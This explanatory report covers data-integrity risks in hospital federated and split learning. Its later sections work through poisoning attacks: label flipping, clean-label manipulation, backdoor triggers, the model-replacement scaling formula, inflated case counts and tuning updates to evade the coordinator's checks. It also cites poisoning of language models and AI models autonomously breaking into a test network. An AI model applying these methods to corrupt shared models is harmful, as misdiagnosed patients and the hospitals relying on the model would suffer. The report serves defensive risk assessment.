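# Federated and split learning in hospitals: data integrity risks and how to test for them

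## What do hospitals exchange in federated and split learning?

Federated learning and split learning let several hospitals train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its patient records on its own computers. The hospitals instead exchange numbers produced during training. In federated learning, each hospital trains a full copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. In split learning, the model is a neural network, which calculates in successive layers. The hospital computes the first layers, a central server computes the rest, and they exchange intermediate values.

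*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives cost, privacy and regulation as reasons why medical records stay scattered across health systems, even where the total number of patients is large. Joint training lets health systems learn from these scattered records together, but no participant sees all the data, so none can check all of it.

As of 2026, hospitals use these methods mostly in research. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies, most often on cancer, COVID-19 and neurological disease. *Föderiertes Lernen* (idw, 2026), a German press release, describes a recent example, a model that generates synthetic CT images for planning radiotherapy. The model demonstrates feasibility but is not yet in routine use. *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare* (Santos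 and Keane, 2026) cites a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of healthcare studies of federated learning involved real clinical application.

### One round of federated learning

For this purpose, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer runs cases with known answers through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the federated version for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Among hospitals, one round goes as follows.

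1. The coordinator, the party that runs the central server, sends the current model to every site, meaning every participating hospital (papers often say "client").
2. Each site trains its copy on its own cases. It works through them in small batches, adjusts the parameters after each batch, and may go through the whole set several times.
3. Each site subtracts the parameters it received from those it now has. The difference is its update, which it sends to the coordinator.
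4. The coordinator combines the updates into a single change and applies it. The result is the new shared model, and the next round starts from there.

In practice a little more travels than the update. Foley, Sheller and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFL*, describe open-source software that ran the FeTS brain tumour federation of 71 clinical sites. With it, a site returns its new parameters along with summary figures such as the model's accuracy and the number of local cases. (Sending the new parameters instead of the difference changes nothing, since the coordinator knows what it sent out.)

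The usual rule for step 4 is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025), in *Federated Learning*, found it in common use for every type of medical image they reviewed. It is an average in which each site counts in proportion to its cases:

G(t+1) = G(t) + Σ wᵢ × updateᵢ

Here G(t) is the shared model at the start of round t, and wᵢ is site i's share of the cases across all sites. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the sites' new models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to 1.

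The table shows the arithmetic for an invented federation of five hospitals that together hold 10,000 cases. The last two columns use invented updates to follow one parameter through one round, out of the thousands or millions a model would have.

| Hospital | Cases | Weight | Update to one parameter | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.40 | +0.020 | +0.0080 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.25 | +0.010 | +0.0025 |
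| C | 1,500 | 0.15 | −0.010 | −0.0015 |
| D | 1,200 | 0.12 | +0.030 | +0.0036 |
| E | 800 | 0.08 | −0.050 | −0.0040 |

The contributions sum to +0.0086, so the parameter moves from 0.5000 to 0.5086. Hospital E returned the largest change of the five, in the opposite direction to A's. E's small weight reduces the effect of that change, but its contribution still cancels half of A's. The calculation is the same whether E has unusual patients or a broken data export.

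The weights depend on each site reporting its own case count correctly. If someone at E typed 8,000 instead of 800, E's weight would rise from 0.08 to 0.47 and A's would fall to 0.23. The number of cases also affects training before any averaging. With batches of 32, hospital A makes 125 adjustments in one pass through its data and E makes 25, so A's copy of the model has more chances to move away from the starting point.

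Every round begins with the coordinator sending everyone the same model, because averaging separately trained networks can fail if they start from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two models for reading handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was bad when the models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone.

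On medical data, federated learning performs nearly as well as training on pooled data. In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) trained models to outline brain tumours on MRI scans from ten institutions. They scored the models by Dice, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 to 1. On a test set from Washington University, the federated model scored 0.771, compared with 0.782 for a model trained on the pooled data and an average of 0.666 for models trained at single institutions. The federated model needed 2.26 times as many passes through the data as the pooled model. The scans came from a public collection, which the researchers divided by original hospital. Santos and Keane propose a six-level scale from 0 (no federation) to 5 (fully autonomous), on which this experiment is at Level 2, simulated federation with real differences between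 hospitals.

### One batch of split learning

Suppose hospital C has a batch of 32 chest X-rays. The hospital runs the first layers of the network, h, and the coordinator runs the remaining layers, f, so the whole network computes f(h(x)) for an image x.

In the forward pass of split learning, the hospital runs its images x through its part of the network, h, which ends at the "cut layer". The outputs of this layer, a = h(x), are the cut-layer activations, which papers often call "smashed data". The hospital sends them to the coordinator with the labels y, the known diagnoses. The coordinator runs the activations through the remaining layers, f, and compares the predictions f(a) with y to compute the loss L, a single number measuring how wrong the predictions were.

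The coordinator then works backwards from the loss L to the cut, calculating how L depends on each of its own parameters and adjusting them. It sends the hospital ∂L/∂a, the gradient at the cut layer, which measures how much the loss would change if each activation, taken separately, rose slightly. The hospital needs nothing else from the coordinator to calculate the gradient for its own layers' parameters, W, because the chain rule gives ∂L/∂W = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂W and it can calculate ∂a/∂W itself. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) set out this procedure for radiology centres in *Split learning for health* and stress that only the gradients at the cut go back to the site.

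In split learning, the coordinator trains on whatever activations and labels the hospital sends, and the hospital trains on whatever gradients the coordinator returns. Neither can check the other's calculation by repeating it, because neither has the other's part of the model.

Split learning requires much more frequent exchanges than federated learning. With batches of 32, one pass through the data of the five invented hospitals takes 314 exchanges between a site and the coordinator, compared with five in a federated round with one local pass. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) lists the resulting delays as a drawback, along with sensitivity to where the designers cut the model.

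The position of the cut also determines how much of the model each party controls. In experiments reported in *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a site training a classifier for colon tissue held 2,832 parameters, whereas it would have held 235,225 under federated learning. For a model that predicted readmission to intensive care from health records, the site held nearly all the parameters (1,556,475 of 1,558,556).

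In basic split learning with several hospitals, one hospital trains with the coordinator, then passes the parameters of its layers to the next, which continues training from there. Unlike FedAvg, this method doesn't give hospitals explicit weights. A hospital's influence depends on how many batches it sends and probably also on when its turn comes. Sheller and colleagues saw such an order effect when institutions trained a complete model one after another, with the result heavily biased towards the last institution's data. A split network is also trained sequentially, but its bias may not be as strong.

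#### Who holds the labels, and who holds which data

In the basic version of split learning, the coordinator receives the diagnoses, which many hospitals will not want. In the U-shaped variant, the hospital keeps them. It computes the first layers of the network, the coordinator computes the middle ones, and the hospital computes the last few layers and the loss. *Split Learning for collaborative deep learning in healthcare* (2019) illustrates this arrangement with three hospitals that share neither raw data nor labels. Each batch needs four transmissions instead of two, because values travel to the coordinator and back in both the forward and backward passes. The coordinator also cannot compare labels with predictions, which is one way to notice that a site's labels are wrong.

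Another variant is for institutions that hold different data on the same patients. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre that holds images and a pathology centre that holds test results. Each centre runs its data through its own partial network, and the coordinator receives both sets of activations joined end to end. *SplitNN-driven Vertical Partitioning* (Ceballos, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of merging them. In a table with one row per patient, vertical partitioning gives each institution different columns. This works only if the institutions' rows line up. If the pathology list slips by one patient, the training data will be wrong even if every record at each institution is correct.

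#### SplitFed

In the relay, only one hospital trains at a time. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by combining split learning with federated learning. All hospitals run their first layers at the same time and send the activations to the coordinator, which returns gradients to each. The hospitals then update their layers and send them to a second server, which averages them using FedAvg and returns the averaged layers to every hospital.

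The coordinator updates its half of the model in one of two ways. In version 1, it processes each site's activations separately and then averages the resulting changes, again weighted by cases. In version 2, it goes through the sites in random order and adjusts its layers after each one, so the case weights apply only to the sites' half. Li and colleagues point out that the hospitals' data is protected only if the second server belongs to a trustworthy third party that does not collude with the coordinator.

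They used version 1 in their comparison. With five simulated sites, accuracy on the colon tissue images was 0.835 for pooled training, 0.823 for federated learning and 0.813 for the split version, and the methods were also close on the other four datasets. However, they assigned cases to the sites at random, which is not how real hospitals get their patients.

### Why a few hospitals differ from a million phones

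*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" training on phones from "cross-silo" training among organisations. Cross-device training can involve up to ten billion phones, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. The coordinator cannot address a particular phone, and each phone will probably take part only once. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 organisations, each identified by name and able to take part in every round. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, for example, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used just two datasets, the Danish and Norwegian registries, to train a model that predicts death within a year of bowel cancer surgery.

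This can both help and harm the soundness of the model. A hospital has an identity and a reputation, and its staff can be contacted. The software that Foley and colleagues describe admits only members with a valid digital certificate, and all parties agree on the training plan and see the code before the first round. A coordinator can also keep a history of what each site has sent, which is impossible with phones that take part only once.

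However, a bad contribution is diluted less when there are few participants. In a round with 1,000 phones holding equal amounts of data, each phone has a weight of 0.001. Hospital E, the smallest of the five invented hospitals, has 80 times that weight. Because E takes part every time, a fault in its records affects every round until somebody finds it. Five sites also provide little evidence of what a normal update looks like.

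### Honest differences between hospitals

That last problem is hard to manage because honest hospitals don't send similar updates. Heterogeneity (often called "non-IID data") means honest differences between sites in patients, scanners, protocols and labelling. Avent and colleagues sort these differences into five kinds. In the table, x is the input, such as a scan, and y is its label; the clinical examples are illustrations.

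| What differs | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(x) | An older scanner produces grainier images |
| How common each diagnosis is | P(y) | A cancer centre sees more tumours than a general hospital |
| How the same diagnosis looks | P(x given y) | One hospital sees a disease early, another late |
| Which label the same input gets | P(y given x) | Two hospitals set different thresholds for an "enlarged heart" |
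| The amount of data | n | A has five times as many cases as E |

Real hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once. Ciupek and colleagues list scanner vendors, acquisition protocols and variation between operators as sources of these differences, and Sheller and colleagues add patient demographics. In Sheller's brain tumour data, models from single institutions did much worse on other institutions' scans than on their own. The effect was milder in the registry study by Wiqvist and colleagues, which used the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The Norwegian model scored 0.802 on Norwegian patients and 0.784 on Danish ones, while the federated model scored 0.791 on Norwegian patients and 0.805 on Danish ones.

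Differences in labelling cause the most trouble when looking for faults. Suppose hospital D reports an enlarged heart at a lower threshold than the others. Its update will push the shared model towards calling borderline hearts enlarged. If hospital D instead used the common threshold but had some corrupted borderline labels, it could send much the same update. The coordinator may be unable to distinguish a local convention from an error or an attack using the update alone, and would have to look at cases or ask the hospital.

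### Integrity, privacy and availability

Joint training can fail on integrity, privacy or availability. Integrity concerns whether the model comes from sound data and honest computation. Privacy concerns whether patient information leaks, for instance when someone reconstructs an image from what a site has sent. Availability concerns whether the system runs when people need it, so a slow hospital that holds up every round is an availability problem. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* describes a melanoma study whose experiments took several days, partly because the sites' computing resources were uneven.

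The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same three headings but defines them by the attacker's goal. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants. That is too narrow for a hospital consortium, since an error in a data export can damage a model as badly as sabotage. NIST also classifies some training-time attacks as availability breakdowns, because users lose reliable service. But under the broader meaning, any model that has learned from corrupted data has an integrity problem, whether it fails everywhere or only on a few chosen patients.

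Keeping records inside the hospital helps privacy but doesn't protect data integrity. It can make integrity harder to check, because a coordinator that never sees the scans cannot notice if half of them are mislabeled. Some consortia may also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator the sum of the updates but not the individual updates. In the invented federation, the coordinator would then see the combined update of +0.0086 but not hospital E's update of −0.050.

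## Who could corrupt the shared model, and how likely is it?

A jointly trained model can be corrupted through one hospital's records, the machine that trains on them, the coordinator's server, or the software and starting parameters that every site shares. The people who could corrupt it differ mainly in which of these they can access.

| Who | What they can change | What they normally cannot change |
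|---|---|---|
| Insider with ordinary access to the image archive or patient records | Images, labels and records that their job lets them edit, at one hospital | The training code, the update, anything at other hospitals |
| Intruder on a hospital's training machine | The training copy of the data, the code, the reported case count and the update | Other hospitals' records and updates |
| Dishonest institution | Everything at its own site, including its answers when somebody asks about odd results | Other hospitals' records and updates |
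| Coordinator | The model each site receives, the weights and the choice of updates; in split learning, also its own layers and the gradients it returns | The hospitals' records |
| Supplier of software or pretrained weights | The code or starting model at every site that uses the product | With weights alone, the hospitals' records; with code that runs inside the hospital, perhaps nothing |

Any of these people can corrupt the model by accident. An analyst can export the wrong column, and a supplier can ship faulty code. Accidents are probably more common than attacks because they require neither a motive nor a break-in. However, the published arguments about likelihood concern deliberate attacks.

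*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats hospital insiders as the main threat. It lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the people who document care in electronic records, all of whom handle future training data in their jobs. It assumes an insider who knows roughly what type of model the hospital trains but cannot see its code or access the training machines. Such an insider can attack the model only by corrupting the training records or labels, which is called data poisoning. The possible motives it lists are harming particular groups of patients, sabotage, rivalry between health systems, ideology and money.

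Even outsiders might get false records into the data. In another scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. The researchers have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent.

An intruder on the training machine can alter the update directly, regardless of what the hospital's data would have produced. This is called model poisoning, and a dishonest hospital can do it too. The coordinator may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because either way the update comes from a recognised hospital with valid credentials. The difference matters in an investigation, since a hacked hospital has more reason to help than a dishonest one. A break-in seems more likely than deliberate poisoning by the hospital, which has a reputation to lose.

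The coordinator can affect every site at once. It could ignore one hospital's updates, change the weights, or send out a model that barely reflects what the sites returned. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, an earlier preprint of work by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025), expressly excludes attacks on the central server as a separate category of threat, so its estimates don't show how likely the coordinator is to be dishonest or hacked.

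A corrupted model from a supplier can also affect many hospitals at once. In the scenario that Abtahi and colleagues construct, a company sells a pretrained medical model, which hospitals adapt. An attacker inserts 1,000 to 2,000 corrupted samples into the company's training data, and 50 to 200 institutions receive the corrupted model. This would be especially hard to trace in a federation because the coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model. If that model already contains the hidden fault, no hospital's update stands out as the source.

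### The case that federation raises the risk

Abtahi and colleagues argue that federated learning lets poisoning spread further and makes it harder to trace. They imagine a network of 20 to 50 institutions that train a model to classify pathology slides. An attacker takes over the system at one institution and sends poisoned updates. The network combines updates using robust aggregation rules, such as the median, which limit how far a few bad updates can move the model. The poisoned updates still get through, and the shared model misclassifies rare cancers at every institution. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovering the attack would take more than a year. Finding the culprit would require a forensic analysis of the model's parameters, which they say health care federations don't currently perform.

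The paper states that the scenario is hypothetical, and the detection time comes from expert judgement rather than measurement. It rates confidence in the scenario as medium, meaning that similar studies in related fields support it. The scenario is based on two general papers on attacking federated learning and on the method's growing adoption. The paper's view of robust aggregation is also unclear, because robust aggregation fails in the scenario but is listed in the table of countermeasures as the primary defence against the same attack.

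How much risk federation adds depends on the alternative. A hospital that trains alone is exposed to its own staff, intruders and suppliers, and one that joins a federation is also exposed to those of every other member. Pooling the same hospitals' records in one place would involve just as many insiders. But with federation, nobody can look through all the records for suspicious cases, and a site can tamper with its model update as well as its data. These two differences from pooling seem to be stronger reasons to think federation adds risk than the number of insiders.

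#### Do 100 to 500 corrupted samples suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 corrupted samples can compromise a health care model, however large the training set. They attribute this to repeated exposure. If training makes three to five passes through the data, 250 corrupted samples expose the model to the attacker's pattern 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of the amount of clean data. In their example, one of 50 institutions contributes 20,000 sound cases and 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned cases make up 0.025% of the joint data, too few for statistical checks to detect.

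Only one of the six rows in their table of supporting studies concerns federated training. It describes a simulation in which one malicious participant used 250 poisoned samples against a language model and succeeded at least 60% of the time. For this row they cite a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues about poisoning language models during instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. They cite the same paper for language models trained without federation. No row covers a federated model for medical images.

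The exposure argument also needs adjusting for FedAvg, because a number that holds for pooled training may not hold for federated training. In the invented federation, corrupted samples at hospital E change E's copy of the model, but E's update has a weight of only 0.08. The low weight may only slow the attack, since more rounds give the samples more chances to have an effect.

The figure of 0.025% is less worrying in a small consortium. Even in the example, the poisoned cases make up about 1.2% of what the one institution contributes. An insider at E would have to alter almost a third of its 800 cases to corrupt 250. Colleagues at E might well notice, although the coordinator would not.

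### The case that published attacks look stronger than they are

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that researchers have often tested attacks under conditions that favour the attacker. Some studies assume that 20% to 50% of participants are malicious, that the same attackers take part in every round, or that attackers can see honest participants' updates. To find out which attacks still work under stricter conditions, they built a test framework called TFLlib and reran published attacks.

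The simulation had 100 participants. In each round the server picked 10 at random and combined their updates using FedAvg, with no defences. At most 10% of all participants were malicious, and in some runs only 1%. The attackers could share information with one another but could not see honest participants' updates. The six datasets covered images, text and tables. One of them, Texas100, contains 67,330 hospital discharge records, which the model sorts into 100 categories.

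The attacks they report on all try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Researchers often report it for the final round alone, but a backdoor that works in round 500 may have failed in round 499. Chen and colleagues therefore use the last tenth of the rounds, n rounds in all, and calculate the average success and how much it fluctuates:

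average = (1/n) × Σ ASRₜ

fluctuation = √[(1/n) × Σ (ASRₜ − average)²]

ASRₜ is the attack success rate in round t, and n is 50 in a run of 500 rounds. They call the fluctuation a variance, but the formula is for a standard deviation. They also measure accuracy on ordinary inputs over the same rounds, because people are likely to notice an attack that ruins the model.

They compared "ideal" conditions, in which participants have similar data and reliable machines, with "practical" ones, which include uneven data, slow devices and dropped connections. Under ideal conditions, several attacks had success rates near 100% on many datasets. Under practical conditions, success depended heavily on the attack and the dataset, and it often fluctuated from round to round. Adding attackers did not reliably increase success. On a dataset of shopping histories, one attack reached a high success rate at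 a particular share of attackers, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that same share.

Several attacks still worked well on both text datasets and on one of the image datasets. On the hospital discharge records, an attack called EdgeCase did much better than the other three. It targets inputs that rarely occur in the training data, and it remained effective with comparatively little loss of accuracy. This result is the closest to medicine, although the simulation divided the records among 100 artificial participants rather than by hospital.

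Chen and colleagues present these results in charts without exact values, so the size of the drop is hard to state. They also leave out their results for attacks that make the model worse for everyone, which matter to hospitals too.

### Does this reassure a group of five hospitals?

Some of the findings probably carry over to hospitals, because hospitals differ from one another and a compromised one would not normally see the others' updates. But Chen and colleagues designed their study for large numbers of devices such as phones, and part of their argument relies on the server choosing participants at random.

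Chen and colleagues give an example in which the server picks 10 of 100 participants for a round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of those picked are compromised. This treats each pick as independent. If the server picks 10 different participants, 69 are enough, but few attackers could control even that many.

Their other example concerns attacks that need several consecutive rounds. If one participant in ten is chosen each round, a particular participant has a 0.1⁵ chance, or 0.001%, of being chosen in five given consecutive rounds. This figure understates the risk of a sustained attack, because an attacker who controls several participants doesn't need the same one every time. If the attacker controls 10 of the 100 participants, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is chosen in a given round, and the chance of this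 happening in all five rounds is about 13%.

Suppose five hospitals with equal numbers of cases all take part in every round. The table compares an attacker's position in the two settings.

| | 100 participants, 10 picked at random | Five equal hospitals, all taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that include one particular compromised participant | 10% | 100% |
| Its share of the participants in those rounds | 10% | 20% |
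| Its average share over the whole training run | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it is in five given consecutive rounds | 0.001% | 100% |
| Compromised participants needed to make up 40% of a round | 71 of 100, for 99% certainty | 2 of 5 |

An attacker who compromises one hospital in five makes up 20% of the participants in every round, a share that Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic among devices. The hospitals in the invented federation are unequal, so the attacker's weight would be 8% at hospital E and 40% at hospital A.

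The pathology scenario of Abtahi and colleagues also involves less concentrated influence than this, since one institution among 20 to 50 is only 2% to 5% of the participants. They also worry about three to five compromised member states out of 27, or 11% to 19%, in the European Health Data Space, the EU's system for connecting national health data. In a small consortium, a single compromised hospital is a larger share than either.

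Random sampling makes attacks harder among phones but would not protect a small group of hospitals, although an attack from one hospital might still fail. The experiment may not even show that sampling helps much. Chen and colleagues describe two sets of conditions that differ in data, devices and connections, and say that the server sampled attackers at random. If it did so under ideal conditions too, several attacks came close to complete success despite the sampling, and differences between participants weakened them under the other conditions. Hospitals would then keep some of the protection that those differences provide, but perhaps not all of it, since part of the simulated difference came from devices that were too slow or lost their connection.

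A consortium also can't assume that its software will stop an attack. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and listed a specific safeguard against poisoning for only three. Their list doesn't include OpenFL, which the FeTS brain tumour federation used.

### Real incidents and the cost of breaking in

Neither side of this argument relies on a real case of a poisoned hospital federation. Abtahi and colleagues say that none of their eight scenarios describes a documented incident, and they urge action before "theoretical vulnerabilities translate into documented clinical disasters". Their real precedent is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software vendor's product before it went out to thousands of organisations. It shows that attackers do go through suppliers, but it did not involve training a medical model.

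A lack of documented cases would be weak evidence of safety. Hospitals still use federated learning mostly in research, so attackers have had few targets. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary accuracy tests, and a hospital that found corrupted labels might reasonably blame a faulty export. Without an incident rate, nobody can give a meaningful probability of attack.

Chen and colleagues argue that taking over many devices costs too much to be realistic, but an attacker on a hospital federation may need only one training machine. AI is making such intrusions easier. The best recent evidence is a test in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which AI models attacked a simulated company network without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

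AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an enterprise network that had gone through threat modelling and a security design review, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

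Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A hospital might have people monitoring its network, but its systems might also be older and less carefully designed. The test covered only the break-in, which appears to be getting easier quickly. Corrupting a machine-learning model afterwards would take further work.

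*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed more AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors since September 2026. The agency says that AI has made attackers faster and more persistent and has lowered their costs, but that the weaknesses they exploit are not new. The risk to a shared model therefore depends partly on how well the least protected hospital handles basic security.

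## How does one hospital poison a federated model, and how much harm has been measured?

A hospital can poison a federated model by corrupting its training records or by altering the update it sends. If the records are corrupted, the hospital's own training software produces the bad update. Altering the update directly requires more access but gives the attacker far more influence.

Both kinds of poisoning happen during training. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the images it is later given. In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023), for example, one of three clients trained normally and then computed small distortions that made the finished model misclassify brain and lymph node images. Such attacks threaten any image model, including one from a single hospital, so their success rates are not evidence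 about poisoning.

### Corrupting the records

The simplest method is to flip labels. Someone at hospital E marks X-rays with pneumonia as normal, and E's copy of the model learns to miss pneumonia. How much this affects the averaged model depends on how many cases of the disease the other hospitals have. Suppose 10% of the cases at every hospital show pneumonia, and E has 80 of the federation's 1,000 pneumonia cases. If E mislabels all 80, the model can still learn to recognise pneumonia from the other 920. But if E is a specialist centre with 80 of the federation's 100 cases of a rare lung disease, mislabelling those 80 leaves the model only 20 correctly labelled cases to learn from.

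Heterogeneity can therefore make poisoning more harmful as well as harder to notice. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that attackers can exploit skewed local data. *Towards Robust Federated Learning Investigating Poisoning Attacks Under Clients Data Heterogeneity* reports experiments on medical images that varied the share of malicious sites and the amount of poison. In these experiments, greater heterogeneity worsened the effects of poisoning.

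An attacker can also add noise to the images and leave the labels alone. This tends to make the model worse for everyone rather than wrong about chosen patients. The noise helps hide the attack because it looks like an ordinary fault in a scanner or an export.

A more careful method, "clean-label" manipulation, alters images in ways that people don't notice and keeps the correct labels. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* lists it with label flipping among the main kinds of data poisoning. The attacker might change the pixels in an image of a harmless mole so that the network's internal values for it resemble those for a melanoma. A dermatologist who checks the record sees a harmless mole with the right label. The model learns to connect melanoma-like values with the label "harmless" and may later label real melanomas as harmless.

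To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small bright square in one corner, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. Most images stay unaltered, so the model learns to give the false answer only when the square is there.

The trigger can also occur naturally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label cars as "birds" if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. A medical equivalent might be the text that one type of scanner prints at the edge of its images. The attacker would not need to alter any patient's image after training, because the scanner would add the trigger.

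The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because the honest participants' own data contained images more like the green cars, so their updates overwrote that backdoor sooner. If the same is true of medical images, a trigger found only in one hospital's images would be the hardest for the other hospitals' ordinary training to overwrite.

### Replacing the shared model in one round

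An intruder on the training machine can decide what the shared model should become and then calculate the update that produces it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack as "model replacement". The attacker first trains a model X, which works normally but contains a backdoor. In the FedAvg formula, let w be the attacker's weight, u the attacker's update, and H the sum of the other hospitals' weighted updates:

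G(t+1) = G(t) + w × u + H

The attacker wants G(t+1) to equal X. Solving for u gives:

u = (X − G(t)) / w − H / w

The attacker knows X, and also G(t), which the coordinator has just sent out, but not H. Near the end of training this hardly matters. By then the model has learned most of what the hospitals have in common, and the remaining updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each hospital's data. These pull in different directions and almost cancel, so H is close to zero:

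u ≈ (X − G(t)) / w

The attacker takes the difference between X and the current model and multiplies it by 1/w. The coordinator then multiplies it by w when averaging, so the new model is nearly X. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the same multiplier for case-weighted averaging, where it is the number of cases at all participating sites divided by the number at the attacker's site. The multiplier is 12.5 for hospital E, which has 800 of the 10,000 cases, and 2.5 for hospital A.

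If hospital E wants to move the parameter in the earlier example from 0.5000 to 0.5400, it multiplies the difference of +0.0400 by 12.5 and sends +0.5000, which averaging reduces to +0.0400. In the round shown earlier, hospitals A to D together contributed +0.0126, so the parameter would overshoot to 0.5526. Late in training, their contributions might add up to only +0.0005, and the parameter would end at 0.5405.

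Honest updates may not cancel this neatly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that they did not in its experiments, and therefore tuned the multiplier between 1 and the number of participants.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on everyday photographs with 100 participants, 10 of them picked at random by the server each round. One attacker taking part in a single round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then declined gradually, while accuracy on other images stayed the same. Poisoning the data without scaling the update had no such effect in a single round. When attackers could attack repeatedly, controlling 1% of participants and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% and only poisoning their data.

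Their multiplier was 100. A hospital needs a much smaller one, because its weight is larger, and so has less to hide.

### Lying about the number of cases

A hospital can also gain influence without scaling its update, by overstating its case count. In the earlier example, reporting 8,000 cases instead of 800 raised E's weight from 0.08 to 0.47. E would then need a multiplier of only about 2.2 to replace the model in one round.

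The false count has a large effect even if E's update is honest. With true counts, the five updates in the earlier example moved the parameter up from 0.5000 to 0.5086. With the false count, the same updates moved it down to 0.4841, because E's −0.050 outweighed the other four updates combined.

E's update looks normal in this case. The number is easier to question, because the other members of a small consortium probably have some idea how many patients E sees.

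### Why attackers hold back

A coordinator that can see individual updates would easily notice one 12.5 times its normal size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that secure aggregation would hide it, but Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed don't use secure aggregation.

An attacker can respond by scaling the malicious update by a smaller factor. In the word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a multiplier of 100 replaced the shared model completely, but smaller multipliers also gave high backdoor accuracy, and they kept the submitted model closer to the current shared model and more accurate on ordinary text.

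If the coordinator only measures the size of updates, the attacker can train the backdoored model fully and then scale up to the limit. With S as the largest size the coordinator accepts, the multiplier is:

multiplier = S / (size of X − G(t))

Against more sophisticated checks, the attacker can include evasion in the training itself, by minimising a combination of two quantities:

α × (error on ordinary and backdoor cases) + (1 − α) × (how abnormal the model looks)

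A lower α gives more weight to looking normal and less to making the backdoor work. The attacker must know or guess what the coordinator measures.

The choice of trigger also affects how large an update the attacker needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of size 53.3 to teach their model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" halved this to 26.7. Rare triggers seem attractive to attackers because they need smaller updates and honest participants are less likely to overwrite them.

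A hospital that takes part in every round can also move the model gradually. Suppose the other hospitals' updates cancel exactly and E aims for the same model X every round. Each round then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the shared model and X, equal to E's weight times its multiplier. The table shows how much of the original gap E would have closed.

| What E does in each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
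|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends X − G(t) without scaling | 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| Multiplies it by 3 | 24% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| Claims 8,000 cases, without scaling | 47% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Multiplies it by 12.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are probably too high for a real federation, where training on the other hospitals' data would counteract the attack. They still show why an attacker benefits so much from participating regularly.

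Scaling up a malicious model's parameters is not always worthwhile for the attacker. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying them by 5 or 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and made the shared model less accurate, which could reveal the attack.

*DISBELIEVE* (2023) describes an attack on medical imaging models that makes the model as inaccurate as possible while keeping the malicious parameters close to the honest ones. On three public medical datasets, the attack reduced classification performance by up to 28%, despite robust aggregation.

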